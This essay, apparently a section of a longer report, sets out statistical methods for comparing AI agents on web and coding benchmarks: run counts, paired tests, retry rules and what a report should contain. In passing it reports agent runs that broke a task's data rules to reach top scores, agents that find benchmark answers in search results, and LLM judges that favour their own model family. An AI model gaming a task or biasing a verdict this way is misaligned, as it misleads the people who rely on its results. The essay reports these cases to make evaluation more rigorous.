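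Estimates of pass^k are correct on average, but a single estimate can be far off when k is close to the number of attempts. In an example from *AgentWorld* (2026), an agent succeeds in eight of ten attempts, so its estimated pass^8 is 2.2%. The paper describes this as the chance that eight users in a row will have a good experience. But if the agent's true success rate is 80%, that chance is 17%. With nine successes the estimate would have been 20%, and with ten it would have been 100%.

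*Don't Pass@k* (2025) likewise warns that pass@k rankings become unstable when k approaches the number of attempts. This applies to Microsoft's pass@3, which came from exactly three runs, but the benchmark's size reduces the problem. With about 595 tasks, independent chance variation gives the score a standard deviation of at most 2 points.

Pass^k is also sensitive to the pass mark because it requires every attempt to succeed. *Claw-Eval* scores each attempt and counts 0.75 or more as a pass. Raising the mark to 0.90 reversed the pass^3 order of about one in eight pairs of models.

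A low pass^k can mean either that an agent is erratic or that it is incapable. Agent B has a pass^10 of 0.1%, barely above the 0% of an agent that never succeeds. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore measures consistency separately from success, so an agent that always fails a task counts as consistent on it.

Test conditions also affect pass^k. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues compared three runs in an identical desktop environment with three runs in which two had cosmetic changes to the environment that did not affect the task. Claude's pass^3 fell from 61.2% to 55.7% and GPT-5's from 45.4% to 41.6%, while Kimi's hardly changed. Only Claude's drop was statistically significant. If the effect is real, repeated runs in an identical sandbox overstate how reliably an agent would work on websites that change between visits.

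Environment errors, by contrast, make an agent look less reliable than it is. If an agent never makes a mistake but random outages interrupt 5% of its attempts, its pass@1 is 95%, its pass@10 is practically 100% and its pass^10 is 60%. Allowing a few retries after errors would raise pass@1 by 5 points and pass^10 by 40, so two developers with different retry rules could publish very different pass^10 scores for the same agent. Retries do not help when a site blocks the agent every time. Awadallah and colleagues suspect that such blocking explains the low scores on property websites, where even the GPT-5 agent completed 34% of tasks.

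## What a report should contain before an improvement is accepted

A clear retry rule removes one way to inflate a score. The developer of a new agent must still show that it beats the old one by more than chance would explain, and can calculate in advance how many runs that requires.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose an evaluator runs two agents n times each. Let s be the standard deviation of scores between runs of the same agent, and let d be the real gain. Each agent's average score has a variance of s²/n, so the difference between the two averages has a variance of 2s²/n. That difference estimates d with a standard error of s√(2/n).

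The evaluator accepts the gain if the observed difference exceeds z_a standard errors. With z_a = 1.96, two equally good agents would differ by that much, in one direction or the other, 5% of the time. For a real gain to clear this bar 80% of the time, it has to lie another z_b = 0.84 standard errors above it. Therefore d = (z_a + z_b) × s√(2/n), which rearranges to

n = 2(z_a + z_b)² s² / d²

Bjarnason and colleagues derive the same formula. The table applies it to the median standard deviation from their coding runs, 1.5 points, and to the 2.9 points estimated for Browser Use's agent on 106 live tasks:

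| Real gain | Runs per agent, s = 1.5 | Runs per agent, s = 2.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 36 | 132 |
| 2 points | 9 | 33 |
| 3 points | 4 | 15 |
| 5 points | 2 | 6 |
| 10 points | 1 | 2 |

Detecting a gain half as large requires four times as many runs. Raising the chance of detection from 80% to 95% increases the number of runs in the table from nine to 15.

Too few runs can also exaggerate a gain. With s = 2.9 and one run per agent, the observed difference has to exceed 8 points to pass the threshold. If the real gain is 2 points, this happens about 7% of the time, and the measured gain is then at least four times the real one.

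The formula treats s as known, so an evaluator who estimates it from the same few scores needs about one extra run per agent. The formula also assumes that scores are normally distributed. Bjarnason and colleagues checked this for their twelve configurations and found a clear departure from normality in only one, though ten runs are enough to reveal only fairly large departures.

More tasks reduce s, but they don't reduce the total number of attempts. If tasks are equally unstable, s² is inversely proportional to the number of tasks, so a benchmark with three times as many tasks needs a third as many runs. Detecting a 2-point gain with Browser Use's level of instability takes about 7,000 attempts across both agents either way. On the *Online Mind2Web* leaderboard at Princeton, the top entry cost $171 for 300 attempts and an entry with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577. At those prices, 7,000 attempts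 would cost about $4,000 or $37,000. (The leaderboard warns that a counting error has doubled some of its costs.)

### Two agents on the same 300 tasks

The formula applies to a fixed list of tasks. To test whether an agent would also do better on other tasks of the same kind, Miller recommends subtracting one agent's score from the other's on each task and analysing the differences.

Suppose two agents, Old and New, each attempt the same 300 tasks once:

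| | New passes | New fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old passes | 160 | 20 |
| Old fails | 35 | 85 |

New passes 195 tasks (65%) and Old passes 180 (60%). Treating the two scores as independent gives a standard error of 3.9 points for the difference and a 95% interval from −2.7 to 12.7 points.

The paired calculation gives New +1 on 35 tasks, −1 on 20 and 0 on the other 245. The variance of these values is 55/300 − 0.05² = 0.181, so the standard error of their average is √(0.181/300), or 2.5 points. The interval narrows to between 0.2 and 9.8 points. Pairing helps because tasks that are hard for Old also tend to be hard for New. The correlation between their results is 0.61, and Miller suggests publishing this correlation beside the difference.

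Mustahsan and colleagues recommend McNemar's test, which uses only the 55 tasks on which the agents' results differ. The test statistic is (|35 − 20| − 1)²/55 = 3.56, just below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. A gain that is significant under one reasonable test but not another needs more data.

That data could come from more runs or more tasks. Suppose two runs of the same agent disagree on 14% of tasks, or 42 of the 300. Each agent's average variance per task is then 0.07, half the disagreement rate. Together the agents account for 0.14 of the 0.181 above, and the remaining 0.041 comes from New being genuinely better at some tasks than at others. After K runs of each agent, the standard error for tasks of this kind is

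√((0.041 + 0.14/K) / 300)

For this particular list of 300, the 0.041 drops out:

| Runs of each agent | Standard error, these 300 tasks | Standard error, tasks of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 points | 2.5 points |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The first five runs help with both questions. After that, extra runs mostly measure the same 300 tasks more precisely. Even with unlimited runs, the evaluator could not reliably detect a gain below about 3.3 points on tasks of this kind. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable gain from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions.

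Tasks on the same website complicate this, because an agent that handles one Amazon task well will probably handle the next one well too. Miller's clustered standard error accounts for this correlation, and on one reading benchmark it was three times the ordinary standard error. If each site has m tasks whose differences have a correlation of r, the variance is multiplied by about 1 + (m − 1)r. With r = 0.05, WebVoyager's 43 tasks per site would raise the standard error by about 75%. Online-Mind2Web spreads 300 tasks over 136 sites, so its standard error would rise by about 3%. If the claim is about the web in general, the number of sites matters as well as the number of tasks.

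### The intraclass correlation

Mustahsan and colleagues propose publishing another number beside the success rate. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks:

ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

Here σ_b² is the variance of the agent's success rate from task to task, and σ_w² is the average variance between attempts at the same task. The ICC is 1 when the agent always gets the same result on a given task and 0 when every task has the same chance of success. Mustahsan and colleagues call values of at least 0.75 good and values below 0.5 poor.

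One study tested two search agents 64 times on each question in GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. It measured consistency with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of score variance that comes from differences between questions rather than between repeated runs. On GAIA's 26 hardest questions, the GPT-4o agent had a success rate of 6.6% and an ICC of 0.304, while the GPT-5 agent had 44.2% and 0.629. The study concludes that GPT-5's gain is genuine because consistency improved along with the success rate.

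The gain is certainly genuine, since 38 points over 64 trials leaves little room for doubt, but the ICC isn't what shows it. For pass-or-fail results with an average success rate of μ on N tasks, the standard deviation of a single run's score is

s = √((1 − ICC) × μ(1 − μ) / N)

This gives 4.1 points for GPT-4o and 5.9 for GPT-5, so the agent with the better ICC had the noisier score. GPT-4o's score varied less because the agent nearly always failed.

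Mustahsan and colleagues also advise trusting an improvement only if the ICC rises, but this rule would reject some agents that are better than the ones they replace. Suppose an old agent always passes half of the tasks and always fails the rest, so its ICC is 1. A new agent still always passes the first half and now passes the others on 60% of attempts. Its success rate is 80% instead of 50%, but its ICC is only 0.25.

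The ICC also depends on which tasks are in the benchmark. For example, an agent with a 95% chance of success on every task has an ICC of 0. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend publishing σ_w² as well, which is more useful because it is used directly to calculate how many runs are needed. They found that the ICC stabilizes after 8 to 16 trials on structured tasks but takes 32 or more on complex ones. Because the ICC cannot establish whether an agent has improved, it is hard to justify requiring that many trials just to estimate it.

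*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses the same statistic to measure something different, the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between agent configurations. This version does matter for rankings. If the share is 0.5 for one run, averaging four runs raises it to 0.8. Repeated runs were badly needed in that experiment because 42% of the combinations of configuration and task ran to completion in some runs but not others.

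### What live websites require

On live websites, more runs won't fix a comparison if the two agents faced different conditions. Suppose again that a site blocks agents a quarter of the time, and that both Old and New succeed 80% of the time when they get through. If they attempt a task on different days, the difference between their results has a variance of 0.48. If they attempt it under the same conditions, the blocking affects both equally and the variance falls to 0.24, which halves the number of runs needed. Evaluators should therefore run both agents on each task a few minutes apart, in random order. The agents also need separate accounts, because items that one leaves in a shopping basket may otherwise still be there when the other runs.

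A report should give the dated version of the task list used for each score, because repairing tasks changes the test. Terminal-Bench 2.1 revised 28 of the coding benchmark's 89 tasks. In *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) measured a 3.0-point change in one model's score and cited an audit that found shifts of up to 12 points for stronger agents.

Before seeing any results, the evaluator should also decide which tasks and attempts to exclude. In *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents try to make scientific programs run faster. The provider's safety system stopped Claude Opus 5.5 on three of the 32 tasks. Its score is 59.4% if those tasks count as failures and 65.6% if they are excluded, and Liu and colleagues report both. An evaluator who chose between the two after seeing the results could raise the score by about 6 percentage points.

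Attempts that break the rules need the same treatment. Among 312 runs in which agents improved a flight-delay program, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found ten that broke the task's data rules, including the seven highest-scoring runs. The web equivalent is an agent that finds the benchmark's answers in a search result.

Both agents need the same retry rule. Liu and colleagues replace a run if the infrastructure or the model's provider fails, but count a timeout or running out of memory as the agent's failure. Raoof and colleagues gave larger models a longer time limit because a slow model may need an hour for the same number of steps that a fast one completes in ten minutes. A customer waiting for an answer might prefer the same limit for every model, and either choice is defensible if the report states it.

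The report also has to name the judge. In *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared the same coding trajectories, produced by agents built on those two models. The judges picked different winners in 23% of comparisons. In 18% of all comparisons each judge preferred the agent from its own family, and in 5% each preferred the other's. Pleasantness, the most subjective of the five qualities they judged, accounted for many of these disagreements. For a close contest, a judge from a third model family or human graders would be a better choice.

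The report should also specify the scaffold and the country from which the agents browse. Raoof and colleagues tried to reproduce a reported score of 62.4% for a coding model called OpenSWE-32B, but measured 44.0% on a 100-task sample. The model's developers had sent them some of the settings but had not released the full evaluation software, and Raoof and colleagues could not explain the gap.

Finally, outsiders need the result of every attempt on every task to make a paired comparison. The Princeton leaderboard encrypts the trajectories it publishes so that researchers can inspect them without search engines indexing the answers.

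### When the claim concerns a training method

If a developer claims that a training method produces better agents, the report should include results from more than one training run, because repeated evaluations of one trained model measure only that model.

Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, trained an agent with 35 billion parameters to correct specific mistakes on resettable copies of websites. On a copy of the job site Indeed, the agent did not click the "Remote" filter because it wrongly treated the filter as already on. After each of five training runs, they measured how often the agent clicked correctly at that point in new attempts. The rates were 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76%. In an earlier draft, they had reported 0 out of 14 and concluded that training could not fix this mistake.

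To find the source of the variation, the researchers collected three batches of training data and trained on each batch eight times, changing only the seed, the number that sets the random choices made during training. For the Indeed mistake, the batch of data accounted for 48% of the variance and the seed for at most 10%. Most of the rest was variation between training runs that neither factor explained. Testing the same trained model again gave exactly the same result, so a developer who repeated only the test would have missed all of this variation.

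But the zero applies to single decisions on saved screens. On complete tasks, two identical evaluations gave five successes out of five and then none out of five. Sahu and Pandey traced the difference to a server that reloaded the model before every attempt, and keeping the model loaded fixed it.

They also estimate that, with a standard deviation of about 30 points between training runs, a single comparison would make a real 7.7-point gain look like a loss 33 to 44% of the time. The arithmetic is right, but the 30-point figure describes one kind of click on one website. An average over many different tasks should vary far less between training runs.

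Raoof and colleagues measured something closer to this case by using reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter coding agent three times, with slightly different settings. The average score differed by at most 1.6 points on their main benchmarks and 2.0 on a second group. They conclude that their gain of about 5 points on the main benchmarks is unlikely to be luck, which seems reasonable. Scores on individual benchmarks varied more. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the three trained agents scored 13.5%, 8.6% and 12.4%.

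The same experiment suggests how to read their comparison of eight sources of training data, each used for one training. The best source averaged 21.7% and the second best 17.4%, a gap about twice the 2-point spread between the three repeated trainings. The seven sources below the best averaged between 14.1% and 17.4%, with neighbours at most 1.3 points apart, so their order means little. The true spread between repeated trainings could also be larger than 2 points, because all three used the same data and starting model, and the choice of data was the largest source of variation for the Indeed mistake.

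If a developer trains R models and evaluates each one K times, the variance of the average score is

σ_train²/R + σ_eval²/(R × K)

Suppose σ_train is 1.0 point and σ_eval is 1.5. If a developer trains one model and evaluates it ten times, the average score has a standard deviation of 1.1 points. Training five models and evaluating each one twice also takes ten evaluation runs, but reduces the standard deviation to 0.65 points. Training more models is expensive, though. One of Raoof and colleagues' training runs used 24 large graphics chips for about 46 hours. A developer who can't afford five such runs can still make an honest claim about the one model they trained.

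### When one run is enough

Bjarnason and colleagues accept that a 10-point gain may need only one run, and that repeats are a burden for academic groups like their own. Accelerate Bench shows that an evaluator can learn a lot on a limited budget. Liu and colleagues ran 16 agents once each and repeated only two of them, which had standard deviations of 2.5 and 4.4 points. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 67.4%, and paired intervals put it at least 13.4 points ahead of every agent built on another company's model. Below the two Claude agents, the intervals did not separate any two adjacent agents. One run each is enough for these findings, as long as readers don't treat the lower half of the table as a ranking.

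These intervals cover each agent's own randomness as well as variation between tasks, although Liu and colleagues write that they cover only the latter. The spread of single-run differences from task to task already includes that randomness, which contributed 0.14 of the 0.181 for Old and New. The intervals leave out only disturbances that affect many tasks at once. An evaluator with a single run of each agent and a reasonable number of tasks can therefore still publish a valid error bar, though it will often be too wide to support the claim.

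A developer who claims a higher success rate cannot support it with the stability of a composite index, because the pass rate can vary much more between runs. Podivilov and colleagues ran one agent five times on 32 coding scenarios. Its quality index, an average of six measures including the pass rate, had a standard deviation of only 0.94 points out of 100. Yet 16 of the 32 scenarios passed their automatic checks in some runs and failed in others. Based on those disagreements, the pass rate alone has a standard deviation of about 6 points.

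Rankings can also be stable when scores aren't. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that 15 tasks per benchmark reproduced the ranking from the full data with an average correlation of 0.93, at an estimated 82% lower cost. With 30 tasks, the correlation was 0.98. A small subset of tasks can therefore show roughly where an agent ranks. But a rank correlation can be high because strong agents reliably beat weak ones, even if agents with similar scores often swap places, so it is weak evidence that a claimed 2-point improvement is real.

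### Cheaper designs

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) recommends testing new agents only on tasks of medium difficulty, since tasks that every agent passes or every agent fails don't help to rank them. The paper reserves full runs for special cases, such as a check for drift or a large jump in ability. On the live web those checks would have to be frequent, because a redesign can make a medium task impossible. An agent's results are also likely to vary most on medium tasks, so some of the runs saved by using fewer tasks may be needed to repeat the remaining ones.

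Running every task twice and then repeating only those where the two attempts disagree saves many attempts but biases the score. Suppose an agent succeeds on a task 90% of the time. Both attempts pass 81% of the time, and the evaluator records 100%. They disagree 18% of the time, and fresh attempts then average 90%. The expected score is 0.81 + 0.18 × 0.9, or about 97%. The method scores hard tasks too low and easy ones too high, so it overstates the score of an agent that finds most tasks easy. It is safer to pick the unstable tasks from old runs and then give both agents the same number of new attempts at each.

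Stopping as soon as the difference looks significant makes false improvements more likely. If two agents are equally good, an evaluator who tests at the 5% level after each of five equal batches of runs will find an improvement about 14% of the time. A small pilot avoids this by letting the evaluator fix the number of runs before the real comparison starts. Two runs of each agent are enough to estimate the variance from task-level disagreements, and the formula then gives the number of runs needed.

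Confirming some gains would take too many runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that telling the agents in their experiment apart would take 39 to 113 runs of each. They also found that keeping the best rule-abiding program from three attempts reliably gave a better program than a single attempt. Someone who only needs a good program, and can test it, may not need to know which agent is better.

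### What leaderboards and developers publish now

The Princeton leaderboard lists only one run per agent for Online-Mind2Web, although it was built to show the range of scores across several. Its first two entries scored 42.3% and 40.0%, a gap of seven tasks out of 300. If outcomes are independent, the difference between two such runs has a standard deviation of up to 4 points, so the order of these entries could easily be due to chance. The maintainers have paused updates and say they are "currently focusing on measuring reliability in AI agents".

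Comparing many agents on a leaderboard also makes false positives more likely. If 15 pairs of neighbouring agents are all equally good and each comparison is independent, there is a 54% chance that at least one pair will show a significant difference at the 5% level. *evalci* (2026) presents free software that calculates paired intervals from a table of per-task results and corrects for the number of comparisons. On one public leaderboard, a third of the gaps between neighbours were not significant after that correction. A developer who tries 15 versions of an agent and reports only the best has the same problem, and readers can't correct for it unless the developer states how many versions there were.

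Developers vary a good deal in how much evaluation detail they report. Microsoft gives the number of runs and the retry rule in its Fara-7B report, while OpenAI does not name the judge for Online-Mind2Web in its GPT-5.4 report.

The table lists the requirements, with entries for the imaginary comparison of Old and New, assuming that ten runs of each agent confirmed the 5-point gain.

| What to report | Example |
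|---|---|
| The claim | New beats Old on web tasks of this kind |
| Both agents' settings | Model version, scaffold code, temperature, and limits on steps, time and tokens |
| Task list | Version of 1 November, 300 tasks on 136 sites, with the exact dates inserted into each task |
| Exclusions | Four impossible tasks, removed and listed before the first run |
| Runs | Ten of each agent, a number fixed after a two-run pilot |
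| Versions tried | Three versions of New, chosen on a separate set of tasks |
| Schedule | Both agents attempted each task within ten minutes, in random order, from 3 to 14 November |
| Location | One city, with the same browser provider and type of network address |
| Retries | Up to two after a connection failure, none after a completed attempt, with the number for each agent |
| Judge | Model, version and instructions, plus its false passes and false failures for each agent on a sample that people also graded |
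| Scores | 65% and 60%, with the standard deviation between runs |
| Difference | 5 points, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 6.3 for these tasks and 2.3 to 7.7 for tasks of this kind |
| Repeated attempts | Pass@k and pass^k only with k stated, beside pass@1 |
| Retraining | None, so the claim covers this model and not the training method |
| Files | The verdict on every attempt, with encrypted trajectories |

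A developer who can't supply all of this should start with the verdict and trajectory for every attempt. Others can use the verdicts to calculate the intervals or drop a disputed task, and the trajectories to grade the attempts again.
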